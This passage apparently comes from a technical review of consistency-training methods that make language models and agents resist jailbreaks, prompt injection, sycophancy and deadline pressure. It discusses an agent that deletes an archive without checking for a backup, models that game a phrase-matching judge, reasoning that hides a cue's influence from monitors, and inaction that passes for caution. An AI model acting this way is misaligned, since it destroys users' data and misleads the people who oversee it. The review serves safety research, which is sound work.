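| Gemma 4 E4B | 100 / 96 / 98% | 88 / 33 / 57% | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2% |

ACT outperformed BCT in most of these tests and did very well against jailbreaks. Part of its lead may come from tuning, because Shah and colleagues adjusted ACT's settings for each model but used nearly the same recipe for BCT throughout. ACT also reduced general ability more, lowering MMLU accuracy by 5.0 points on average, compared with 1.7 for BCT. In the injection experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ordinary tasks without an attack fell from 88.8% to 72.1% under ACT. BCT caused a much larger drop on Phi-4-reasoning, from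 69.6% to 6.7%.

The fixed attacks made ACT look more robust than it was. On three standard injection tests, ACT brought the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B below 3%, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 59% of cases. A developer who tests an agent only on a fixed list of pressure messages could likewise overestimate how cautious it is.

ACT also protected these models when the attacker controlled their reasoning. Shah and colleagues gave each defended model a jailbreak and a chain of thought in which the undefended model had decided to comply. The ACT models refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models followed the supplied reasoning.

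This result seems to conflict with the prefill results because the two studies trained ACT on different data. Gautam and colleagues used pairs that differed only in the prefilled words, on which ACT's loss is zero. Shah and colleagues used reworded requests, which do change the activations at the end of the prompt. Their models were apparently already set to refuse before the reasoning began, and still refused when someone replaced the reasoning. ACT can therefore protect somewhat against prefilled text, but not by training on examples of it.

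Part of what ACT taught was a fairly simple change in the model's activations. Shah and colleagues calculated the average difference between the ACT model's activations and the original's on the shared tokens. Adding a large multiple of this difference to the original Qwen3-8B's activations made it refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting it from the ACT model's activations cut refusals to about 1%. With the addition, the original model also refused 21% of harmless prompts. The effect was similarly clear in Qwen3-1.7B but only partial in the other three models. An agent would need to learn behavior more varied than refusal, such as when to ask and what to check.

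### What this means for agents

A demo in the engineer's first message suits ACT well, because the same message without the demo is a natural counterpart. But matching activations at the end of that message may not be enough, because the agent doesn't decide whether to delete the archive until several steps later, after it lists the folders and fails to find a backup.

A developer could extend the pair to that point by recording the folder listing and the failed search once, then placing them after both versions of the request. Every token after the demo would then have a counterpart, up to when the agent chooses its next action. This idea is untested. Shah and colleagues studied only single-turn attacks and name agents that meet hostile text partway through a task as future work.

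Accumulated pressure is a harder problem. The original request contains no errors, so the tokens in twenty failed tool results have no counterparts there to match. Matching only the request would be useless, because it comes before the errors and its activations are the same with or without them.

Gautam and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model to stay calm through 20 rounds of rejection. They matched a stretch of the conversation that included the model's latest answer and the user's rejection, although the clean prompt contained only the question. All three internal methods failed. Gautam and colleagues also attribute the failure to the fact that the methods adjust every part of the activations when only a small part carries the frustration. That explanation is less convincing, since the same methods worked on sycophancy without singling out the relevant part.

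In a forum post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend internal methods when added text causes the failure and each token has a clean counterpart. They recommend BCT when the failure develops over the whole run. BCT needs only a good next step to train on. For the database agent after twenty failed calls, that step could be to report what it has tried and ask whether it may delete the archive. But the agent's answer to the original request wouldn't mention those calls, so someone would have to edit that answer or produce the target another way.

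## Training on responses the model gives during training

BCT trains the database agent on an answer it wrote before training, such as "No backup found. May I delete the archive?" The loss never depends on what the agent would write after "I'll delete the archive now". So if the trained agent still starts with those words in 2% of pressured runs, BCT has not trained it on how to continue.

A developer can instead let the agent answer the pressured prompt during training and correct what it writes. Three methods do this. One compares the probability of each word between the two versions of the prompt, another compares how often a behaviour occurs, and the third compares the average reward.

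### What a fixed answer leaves open

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, describe the problem with a *recovery probability*, the chance that a model ends up refusing a harmful request after its reply has begun with the words $w$:

$$r_\theta(\hat{x}, w) = \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid \hat{x}, w)\; r_\theta(\hat{x}, wv)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the cued prompt, $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $wv$ is the opening with $v$ added. Recovery therefore depends only on what the model does at $w$ and afterwards. Fine-tuning on one fixed refusal adjusts only the probabilities along that refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a bad opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening can change independently of its behaviour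 after another. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so some caution may carry over, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

One experiment tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained with an earlier defence, which fine-tunes on standard refusals. When made to continue from the first few tokens of 59 harmful answers, this version often complied or produced broken text. A version trained on its own responses refused or deflected more often at every opening length tested, though it still refused too many harmless requests.

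This mismatch is generally called *exposure bias*. A model trains on text from elsewhere but has to continue its own text when people use it. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives this as the reason to train on the model's current samples. In BCT, the model writes its own training targets, but it writes them for a different prompt and with its old parameters.

### Scoring each word against a frozen copy

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, by Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, replaces the recorded answer with a frozen copy of the original model. Each training step has three parts:

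1. The model answers the cued prompt, usually several times.
2. The frozen copy reads the clean prompt followed by the same answer, and the trainer records how probable it finds each token.
3. The trainer adjusts the model so that its probabilities move towards the copy's.

For each token $y_t$ of an answer $y$, the trainer computes

$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{x})$$

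The first term comes from the model in training, which sees the cue, and the second from the frozen copy, which doesn't. A positive $\delta_t$ means the cue made the token more likely, and training then makes it less likely.

Suppose the demo leads the database agent to start with "Deleting" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, while the frozen copy, which is not given the demo, has these probabilities reversed. "Deleting" then gets a $\delta_t$ of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ and "No" gets −2.2, for an average of about 1.8 when weighted by the agent's probabilities. This average is the *reverse KL divergence* between the two sets of probabilities. It is large when the model often writes something that the copy almost never would, but increases only a little when the model leaves out some of the copy's phrasings. *PolicyAlign* recommends it for safety training because the aim is to rule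 out bad behaviour, not to reproduce every acceptable reply.

If the agent writes "Before I delete this, do you have a backup?", the copy probably also assigns those words a high probability, so training barely penalizes them, unlike under BCT.

To reduce sycophancy, Han and colleagues trained models on 14,222 pairs and tested them on 6,000 prompts with new questions. For jailbreaks, they trained on 100 harmful requests and tested the models with adaptive attackers, as Shah and colleagues did. Each attacker had eight sessions of five attempts per request. The table gives results without training, with BCT and with the on-policy method. The first column of results shows how many percentage points more often the model picked a wrong answer when the user suggested it.

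| Model | Pull of the suggestion (none / BCT / on-policy) | Jailbreak success (none / BCT / on-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 / 6.6 / 2.5 | 100 / 12 / 1% |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 / 6.6 / 3.5 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.6 / 3.3 / 1.2 | 94 / 0 / 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | not tested | 95 / 17 / 0% |

These figures imply that BCT reduced the effect of a suggestion by 36% to 50% and the on-policy method by 74% to 79%. The paper's text gives higher ranges, 36% to 72% and 76% to 85%. Its summaries of the jailbreak results also disagree: the abstract reports that BCT stopped 87% of attacks on average, the main text reports that 5% succeeded, and the detailed results give an average success rate of 9.6%. The on-policy method does better on any of these figures. The two methods performed almost equally against a fixed list of jailbreaks, so the on-policy method's advantage appears mainly when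 the attack adapts.

BCT's perfect score on GPT-OSS-20B means little because the same training nearly destroyed the model's other abilities. The next table, in the same order, shows accuracy on difficult science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and precise instructions (IFEval) after jailbreak training.

| Model | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41 / 39 / 43% | 89 / 88 / 89% | 84 / 45 / 68% |
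| Qwen3-8B | 57 / 17 / 38% | 81 / 57 / 59% | 84 / 77 / 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63 / 4 / 58% | 91 / 7 / 88% | 74 / 10 / 62% |

The on-policy method did less damage than BCT in most cases, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, which is more than "minimal" damage. Part of the difference between the methods may come from the learning rate, which was ten times higher for BCT in this experiment. After sycophancy training, BCT lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy method lowered them by at most about 7.

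### Giving the frozen copy extra information

In their third experiment, Han and colleagues reversed the pairs. In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old child. The frozen copy's prompt also includes a safety guideline against giving uncut cherry tomatoes to children under two, while the model in training gets only the request. That model has to learn to mention the danger unprompted. The training topics included medicines and chemicals, and the test covered animals, children and the outdoors.

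The on-policy method beat fine-tuning on fixed answers in two of three models and matched it in the third. Llama 3.1 8B also answered harmless questions on similar subjects less often, with its score falling from 0.89 to 0.81.

Chen and colleagues' honesty plan also uses a temporary instruction, but it relies on recorded answers. Here, the frozen copy could receive an instruction about backups and score the database agent's current replies, so nobody would have to record new answers.

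The copy still has to be able to behave well. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that training helped more when the added instruction changed the model's behaviour more often. If the agent deletes archives even when told to look for a backup, training it to copy that behaviour won't help much.

On-policy training is also slower, because the model has to write new answers throughout. For sycophancy, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours and cost about $50, while six BCT runs took 2.5 hours and cost $9. These sums are small, but training an agent would probably cost more, because its runs are far longer than an answer to a quiz question.

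The method also penalizes the agent for mentioning the cue. Suppose the agent begins "The engineer has a demo, but", and gave the word "demo" a probability of 20%. The frozen copy's context doesn't mention a demo, so it might give the word a probability of 0.01%. That makes $\delta_t$ about 7.6, more than three times the penalty for "Deleting". Once the word is in the response, it is also in the copy's context, so the penalty for later references is smaller.

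Han and colleagues don't measure how often their models mention the cue. In one of their examples, a user asks for an "unbiased opinion for why D is the answer". The trained GPT-OSS-20B mentions the request, reasons that D is wrong and answers C, so training didn't remove every mention of the cue.

### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, by Imran, Gupta and colleagues, avoids scoring words at all. The developer chooses a behaviour that a program can detect, such as picking the answer that the cue favours. The model then answers the clean prompt and the cued prompt $N$ times each. If $T_i$ is 1 when response $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, the rate on each prompt is the average of $T_i$. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response to the cued prompt by

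$$r_i = -(p_{\hat{x}} - p_x)(T_i - p_{\hat{x}})$$

where $p_{\hat{x}}$ is the rate with the cue and $p_x$ the rate without it. Suppose the database agent acts unsafely in 50% of pressured runs and 10% of neutral ones. An unsafe pressured run then earns $-0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.2$, and a safe one earns +0.2. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

The formula can also make the agent less cautious. If the pressured rate dropped to 5% while the neutral rate stayed at 10%, an unsafe run would get a reward of about +0.05 and a safe one slightly less than zero, so training would push the pressured rate back up. A developer who wants caution should probably switch the reward off once the pressured rate is below the neutral one. Imran and colleagues also allow several reference prompts and use the lowest of their rates as the target, which would help if some neutral versions produce safer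 behaviour than others.

An agent that asks about a backup earns the same reward whether or not it writes "I know you have a demo in ten minutes", so the reward puts no direct pressure on it to hide the demo's influence. Indirect pressure is still possible. If the agent mentions the demo in nearly every run in which it deletes the archive, and in almost no others, punishing deletion also punishes the mention. Imran and colleagues cite earlier evidence that rewarding only the final output can still make a model's reasoning look safer than it is.

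The method needs many samples because it compares rates, not individual answers. An estimate of a 50% rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with 10 runs per version, and 4.4 points with the 128 runs that Imran and colleagues used. Small samples will also usually miss rare unsafe actions. In addition, the trainer scores each response against a rate that includes that response, which introduces a bias proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ runs.

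Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B trained on 64 questions that included an argument for a wrong answer, while BCT used 2,048. Each model gave 128 responses to each of the two versions of a question, for a total of 16,384, so the method needs less data but not less computing.

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. For new cues, rate matching did as well as BCT on Llama and better on GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching also mostly preserved how often models mentioned the cue when they switched to the answer it favoured. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which mentioned the trained cue less often after training but new cues more often on average. In a second experiment with two trained cues, rate matching reduced mentions somewhat, but much less than BCT did.

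The count of mentions included any text that would make no sense without the cue, even an indirect reference that a human reviewer might miss. An agent that kept only such references would still be hard to monitor.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares rate matching with BCT, ACT and attention matching on the same data. Gupta also worked on the original rate-matching paper. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 questions with a suggested answer, then tested them on five other kinds of cue. Rate matching transferred best on both models, but all four methods also made the models follow correct suggestions less.

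On Gemma, much of that advantage came from an accidental preference for answer D. The trained model chose D on 54% of the questions that had no cue, and a model that favours D will resist most cues for A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues gave the original model a similar preference, rate matching did about as well as BCT. Rate matching still led on Llama after this check. An agent could similarly learn to refuse every task that mentions a deadline, which would bring its rate of unsafe actions to zero without making it any better at checking.

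Rate matching on Llama also depended least on where the suggestion appeared. Training always put the suggestion before the question. The other methods lost most of their effect when it came after the answer options, but rate matching's protection on Llama fell by only 23 points when it came just after them. This would be useful if it holds up, because an agent may encounter a deadline in the first message, a later email or a tool result. On Gemma, rate matching showed no such advantage under a stricter count that removed the preference for D.

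### Moving one side of the pair or both

Rate matching fixes its target by rewarding only the cued responses. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, explain what can happen without a fixed side. Suppose an agent is cautious in 90% of neutral runs and 50% of pressured ones, and write these rates as $c_n$ and $c_p$. A symmetric penalty and an anchored one look almost the same:

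$$\Omega_{\text{sym}} = (c_n - c_p)^2, \qquad \Omega_{\text{anc}} = \big(\mathrm{sg}(c_n) - c_p\big)^2$$

The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the neutral rate as a constant. If training could adjust each rate separately, with a step size of 0.1, the rates would change like this:

| Step | Symmetric (neutral / pressured) | Anchored (neutral / pressured) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 / 50% | 90 / 50% |
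| 1 | 82 / 58% | 90 / 58% |
| 2 | 77 / 63% | 90 / 64% |
| Many | 70 / 70% | 90 / 90% |

The symmetric penalty closes the gap by lowering the neutral rate 20 points and raising the pressured rate by the same amount, so the agent is no more cautious on average. The anchored penalty can only raise the pressured rate. In a real model the neutral rate can still drift, but the anchored penalty doesn't reward a drop.

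A separate reward for good behaviour would partly protect the symmetric version. Wang and colleagues study an objective that adds the average risk (the negative of the reward) in the two contexts to $\lambda/4$ times the squared difference between the two risks. They prove that when the anchor has the lower risk, training can reduce this total by making the anchor worse if $\lambda$ is greater than 1 divided by the gap between the risks. With a gap of 0.4, the threshold is 2.5. As the gap narrows, the threshold rises, and the incentive disappears once the threshold reaches $\lambda$. Consistency training alone doesn't reward the agent for being right, so nothing would lift it above 70% again.

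Their method, *anchor invariance regularization* (AIR), adds an anchored penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. They write each task in several forms. The anchors are multiple-choice or true/false questions that a program can mark, and the other forms are open requests, including jailbreaks, that a language model judges. The model being trained answers each form three times. If its average reward on an open form is below its average on the anchors, AIR strengthens the better open answers. If it is higher, they take this as a sign that the model is fooling the judge, and AIR does the opposite.

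They trained Qwen2.5-14B on safety, moral and mathematical tasks. The table shows how often the model got every form of a task right, first on tasks like those in training and then on tasks that other models and procedures generated.

| Tasks | No penalty | Symmetric penalty | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 71 / 14% | 35 / 9% | 85 / 61% |
| Moral choices | 34 / 15% | 7 / 4% | 60 / 48% |
| Mathematics | 65 / 41% | 61 / 42% | 64 / 61% |

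The symmetric penalty made the model worse on safety and moral choices than no penalty did, and the same happened with a second reinforcement learning algorithm. These results are consistent with the penalty worsening performance on the anchors, but they aren't direct evidence of it because the scores combine anchors and open forms. The theorem may not explain the harm either. The best weight for AIR was about 0.0008, which looks far below the threshold for any gap the rewards allow. If the symmetric penalty had a similar weight, something else must have caused the harm.

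Wang and colleagues also tested whether a reliable anchor helps when the reward is easy to exploit. They replaced the judge of open answers with a rule that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry". A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning soon earned nearly full marks, but its behavior was still unsafe according to a strict judge. A model trained with AIR also learned the phrases but scored much better with the strict judge. An agent rewarded for mentioning backups could likewise learn to write about them and delete the archive anyway.

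### Applying the three methods to a whole run

None of these experiments trained an agent with tools, but all three methods could in principle cover a complete run.

In on-policy consistency training, the agent would work through the pressured version on a test server. The frozen copy would read the neutral request followed by the agent's steps and the same tool results, and the trainer would score only the tokens the agent wrote. Unlike ACT, this doesn't require the two prompts to share any text. The developer needs access to the model's token probabilities, and the tool results must make sense in both versions.

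Long runs could weaken the training signal. According to *EOPSA* (2026), when a response starts badly, the frozen copy's guidance breaks down later in the response. After the text "No backup needed, running the delete command", even a copy whose prompt doesn't mention the demo may predict that the deletion will go ahead. *EOPSA* also warns that an extra instruction changes the copy's style, so much of the training affects tone instead of the decision. The copy would be most useful early in a run, before the agent commits to an action.

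Accumulated pressure is a harder case because the agent and the copy would read the same twenty error messages. If the errors alone make the agent reckless, they will make the copy reckless too, and comparing the two will reveal little to correct. Giving the copy an instruction about backups would help only if the copy still followed it after twenty failures.

Rate matching needs only a program that can read the log and check whether the agent deleted the archive without confirming a backup. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. It can also compare runs with different histories, such as a run with one failed attempt to move the archive and a run with twenty, as long as the right action is the same in both. This makes it the most natural of the three methods for accumulated pressure.

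Repeating the original experiment this way with 64 server situations would take 16,384 runs, or about 546 hours of server time at two minutes each, although many could be done at once. Each run would also receive only one reward, which doesn't show which of its 40 steps went wrong.

A developer using rate matching on agents should also protect the neutral behaviour. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that holds the neutral rate near its starting value, but they did not use it. In their quiz questions the cue pointed to a random wrong answer, so the neutral rate had little room to drift. But an agent's habit of checking for backups could weaken during training, which would also weaken the target.

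AIR needs a reward for both versions, and the reward for the neutral version has to be trustworthy. For the database agent, a program could check whether the archive survived and whether the engineer received a question. But the same program could grade the pressured version equally well, so there is much less need for an anchor. The developer could reward safe actions in both versions, which could make the agent safer than it originally was in the neutral one. The mathematics results suggest that AIR might still help. Most of those answers were easy to check, yet AIR raised the share of unfamiliar tasks that the model solved in every form from 41% to 61%. It made no difference on familiar tasks.

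## From single replies to multi-step tool use

Consistency training is simplest when a model gives one reply to each version of a prompt, because both replies answer almost the same text. When an agent takes several steps, its two runs soon stop being comparable. In the database example, the agent starts both runs by listing the folders. It then searches for a backup in the neutral run but deletes the archive in the pressured one. After that, the tool results differ and the two servers are in different states. In the neutral run, the agent's next step is to ask whether it can delete the archive. That question would be pointless in the pressured run, where a careful agent would report the deletion and try to recover the data.

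A trainer therefore can't match the runs step by step. Rate matching avoids the problem by comparing only how often the runs end badly, but then one score has to cover dozens of steps. The trainer can instead compare single decisions by putting the agent in the same situation twice. Two recent methods do this for agents, though neither deals with pressure.

### How much identical runs differ

Two runs can also diverge from the same prompt. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times with an identical prompt, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference between runs came from the model's random sampling.

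Yagubyan compared two runs by counting the calls needed to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence of tools into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. On a scale where 1 means identical, the tool sequences averaged 0.87. The arguments, which are details the model fills in, such as a date or a search term, averaged only 0.69.

Part of that difference comes from the method, which compares arguments call by call in order. If one run makes three calls and the other makes the same three after an extra call, the tool sequences still score 0.75, but the arguments score zero because each call is compared with a different one. A consistency loss that matched runs by step number would have the same flaw.

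In these tasks, a model's runs were correct 90.2% of the time when they used similar sequences of tools, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more. Similarity in the arguments didn't predict success. But the wording of a calendar entry rarely matters, whereas the argument to a delete command determines whether the agent removes temporary files or the only copy of the old orders.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so this is weak evidence about a run of 40 steps. Vague requests made the runs less alike, lowering the similarity of the arguments from 0.72 to 0.52. This could confound a test of pressure, because a hurried message is often vague too. If the engineer writes "just sort it out, the demo is in ten minutes", the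 agent may behave differently because of the missing details rather than the time pressure.

An experimenter has to account for this natural variation by comparing how often neutral and pressured runs differ with how often two neutral runs differ. Suppose the database agent deletes without checking in 10% of neutral runs and 40% of pressured ones. A neutral and a pressured run will differ 42% of the time ($0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4$). But two neutral runs will differ 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$), so counting every difference as an effect of pressure overstates that effect.

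Even the corrected figure can mislead. If the agent deletes in half of its neutral runs, a neutral and a pressured run will disagree 50% of the time whether pressure raises the deletion rate to 100% or lowers it to 0%. The caution gap avoids this problem by comparing the deletion rates directly, but estimating them takes repeated runs.

### Small lapses add up

A long run also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake that it can't undo. Suppose it has a 2% chance of skipping a check at each risky step, and the steps are independent. Its chance of skipping at least one check in ten such steps is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. If pressure raises the rate per step to 5%, that chance rises to about 40%, so an increase of 3 percentage points per step becomes an increase of about 22 points over the run.

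By the same formula, keeping the risk below 5% over ten steps requires a lapse rate of about 0.5% per step. In most of the experiments on single replies, a model that resisted 95% of misleading suggestions would count as a success, but an agent with the same rate would lapse at least once in two out of five ten-step runs.

Real lapses are probably not independent. If the agent is careless only with old archives, its lapses will cluster in a few runs, and fewer runs will contain a lapse than the formula predicts. The formula will instead underestimate that number if failed calls make the agent more careless as a run goes on. So a developer can't calculate the risk of a run from a test of single decisions and has to test whole runs as well.

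### Comparing actions instead of words

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) introduces a form of consistency training for tool calls called cross-interface policy regularisation (CIPR). It is meant to stop agents from relying on superficial features of their tools, such as familiar names. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch forecasts with a tool called "forecast" may fail when the provider renames it, even though the description still explains what the tool does.

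CIPR pairs two versions of the tool list. In the first, neutral labels such as "function_01" replace the tools' names, so the agent has to read the descriptions. In the second, the tools have new labels and a new order, and each has a worse copy beside it, such as one described as slow or out of date. The right tool has a different name in each list, so matching the agent's words would train it to use the wrong name. CIPR instead matches the probability that the agent gives to each action.

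At each decision, the model can call one of the listed tools or answer without a call. The trainer reads the probability that the model begins a tool call and, given that it does, the probability of each tool's name. The trainer knows which tools correspond across the two lists, so the two sets of probabilities can be compared directly.

CIPR does this in two ways. The first keeps the agent's response fixed:

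$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rescore}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the first tool list, and $y$ is a response with $n$ decisions. The tildes mark the same prompt and response with the tools relabelled but no copies added. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action at decision $t$, given everything before it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the previous section, taken over actions instead of words. The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the action probabilities under the first list a fixed target.

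The second term lets the agent respond afresh to each list, because a list with extra tools can call for different reasoning:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rollout}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x', y'_g)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{sg}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_g)\Big]\Big)$$

The agent gives $G$ responses to $x$ and $G$ to $x'$, the prompt with the full second list. The bar denotes the average of the action probabilities, first over all the decisions in a response and then over the responses. Tajdini and colleagues add both terms to an ordinary training objective that rewards correct calls.

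### One decision under pressure

CIPR varies the tools' names, order and neighbours. It doesn't vary pressure, and nobody seems to have used it for that. But the calculation would work the same way for a decision of the database agent. In this invented example, the agent has just found the archive:

| Action | Neutral | Pressured |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the engineer | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Check for a backup | 0.25 | 0.20 |
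| Delete the archive | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The divergence of the pressured probabilities from the neutral ones is

$$0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.70} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.25} + 0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.05} \approx -0.25 - 0.04 + 1.49 = 1.20 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit used with the natural logarithm. Nearly all of the penalty comes from deletion, which has become twelve times as likely. The penalty doesn't depend on how the agent words its question or whether it remarks on the demo. This is an advantage of CIPR over BCT and on-policy consistency training, which both discourage an agent from mentioning the cue.

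The measure also reacts to harmless changes. If the demo only made the agent check more often and ask less often, with probabilities of 0.25 for asking, 0.70 for checking and 0.05 for deleting, the divergence would still be 0.46 nats. A developer could avoid this by counting asking and checking as one cautious action. That would reduce the penalty to zero in this case, but only from 1.20 to 1.14 in the original case.

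Long runs would weaken the signal, because both terms average over all the decisions in a run. If the agent makes 40 decisions and pressure changes only this one, the penalty shrinks from 1.20 nats to about 0.03. The developer would have to pick out the risky decisions and give them more weight.

Deciding which actions count as the same is harder still. CIPR compares which tool the agent calls and ignores the arguments. Many agents work mainly through a single tool that runs any command, so deleting an archive and listing its contents would count as the same action. Tajdini and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent actions are harder to identify when an agent edits a program than when it picks from a list.

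### What the consistency terms added

Tajdini and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 3,920 examples and tested them on 2,501 single-turn tasks from a standard benchmark of tool calls. They also tested the models on versions of these tasks altered in ways that training had not included. Some versions had typos or misleading extra tools. In others, the familiar name belonged to a slower or more expensive copy of the right tool. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on the original tasks, then the average on the altered ones.

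| Model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3 / 40.6 | 84.8 / 76.4 |
| The same model, with neutral tool names in the test | 70.7 / 49.5 | 84.6 / 73.4 |
| Training on varied tool lists | 74.0 / 54.2 | 84.8 / 79.7 |
| Training on varied tool lists, with the consistency terms (CIPR) | 74.9 / 56.1 | 85.0 / 80.7 |

CIPR raised the smaller model's accuracy on altered tasks by 15.5 points, but the consistency terms account for only 1.9 of them. Using neutral names in the test accounts for 8.9, and training on varied lists for another 4.7. On the larger model, the consistency terms added 1.0 point. Each figure comes from a single training run, so gains this small could partly be luck.

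For pressure, the equivalent of training on varied lists would be to reward the agent for acting safely in the pressured versions, without comparing them with the neutral ones. If CIPR's results carry over to agents, this could bring most of the benefit. A fair test of consistency training on agents would have to include it as a comparison.

The results on longer tasks are mixed. On WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated shop and clicks through its pages, renaming the actions "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut an existing agent's average reward from 78.9 to 5.5. After training with the first consistency term, it scored 76.0 with the new names. But the training also taught the agent to imitate its earlier behaviour under neutral names, and Tajdini and colleagues didn't test how much this imitation alone would have raised the reward. When they swapped the names, so that "click"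 meant search, the reward fell to zero with or without the training.

On τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated airline and retail customers over several turns, the larger CIPR model's score dropped the least when the tools changed, but it also started lower. In the retail tasks, it scored 57.3 with the original tools and 56.3 on average with altered ones, while the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 66.7 and 64.0. The scores are uncertain by up to 11 points, but a developer who compared only the drops would pick the model that scored lower in both conditions.

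A model can also lower its CIPR loss by doing less. Of 30,012 altered tasks, the CIPR-trained model answered 388 more without any tool call than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did. Tajdini and colleagues consider this a drawback. A consistency term for pressure could have the same effect, and unhelpful inaction would look like caution to a developer who counted only deletions.

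### Pairs that branch from the same state

CIPR gives every decision the same weight. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, train only on the decision that made a run unsafe. They work with simulated household robots, which may finish a task but leave a hazard behind, such as a burner that is still on. The method has five steps:

1. Let the agent attempt a task until the simulator's rules detect a safety violation.
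2. Have a second model find the step that caused it and write a short correction.
3. Restore the simulator to the state before that step.
4. Let the agent choose again with the correction in its context.
5. Delete the correction and pair the new, safe action with the original, unsafe one.

Both actions now follow the same history, so the pair differs only in the action taken. The trainer briefly fine-tunes the agent on the safe actions, then applies direct preference optimization (DPO) to the pairs. Deleting the correction works like deleting the temporary honesty instruction in the plan that Chen and colleagues reproduce.

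Lee and colleagues compared these pairs with pairs of whole runs, one safe and one unsafe. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 78 tasks and tested it on 32 others. They also tested it on altered tasks with an extra object in the scene or a new object to handle. The table shows how often the agent completed the task safely.

| Training | New tasks | Extra object | New target object |
|---|---|---|---|
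| None | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Imitating safe examples | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| Pairs of whole runs | 0.0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Pairs of whole runs, both completing the task | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| Pairs from the same state | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |

Training on pairs of whole runs barely helped. Two runs can differ in dozens of ways, and DPO makes every step of the preferred run more likely, including steps unrelated to safety. In one task, the agent had to wipe a dirty plate before putting a peach on it. After this training, it skipped the wiping and finished the task.

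Imitating safe examples did nearly as well as the full method. On the 32 new tasks, the full method produced nine safe completions and imitation produced seven. Lee and colleagues also used those tasks to decide which version of each trained model to keep, which somewhat inflates the scores. The altered tasks are probably less independent of the training tasks than they look. Of these, 138 have a new target object, and since only 32 of the safety tasks were held out, many must be reworked training tasks.

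Imitation performed about as well as the full method, which is encouraging for consistency training because BCT is also a form of imitation. These results suggest that BCT could work in long tasks if the examples show a good action at the right moment. Contrasting the good action with the bad one may help a little more.

A developer could adapt the procedure to pressure by replacing the correction with the neutral prompt. The database agent would work through the pressured version until it deleted the archive. The developer would then restore the server, remove the demo from the request, keep the folder listing, and let the agent choose again. If it now asked about a backup, the developer would pair that question with the deletion and place both after the request that mentions the demo. One advantage is that the two versions can't diverge before the decision, because they share every earlier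 step.

The method needs an environment that the developer can restore exactly, such as a copy of a server. That excludes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. The method also needs a dependable way to find the step that caused the harm. Lee and colleagues' judge, which filtered the pairs, agreed with human reviewers on 93% of a sample of 100. But their simulator came with explicit safety rules, and somebody would have to write such rules for a company's database.

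Removing the demo doesn't reduce accumulated pressure, so after 20 failed calls there might be no safe action to pair. A written correction, as in the original method, might still produce one.

### Twenty rejections in a row

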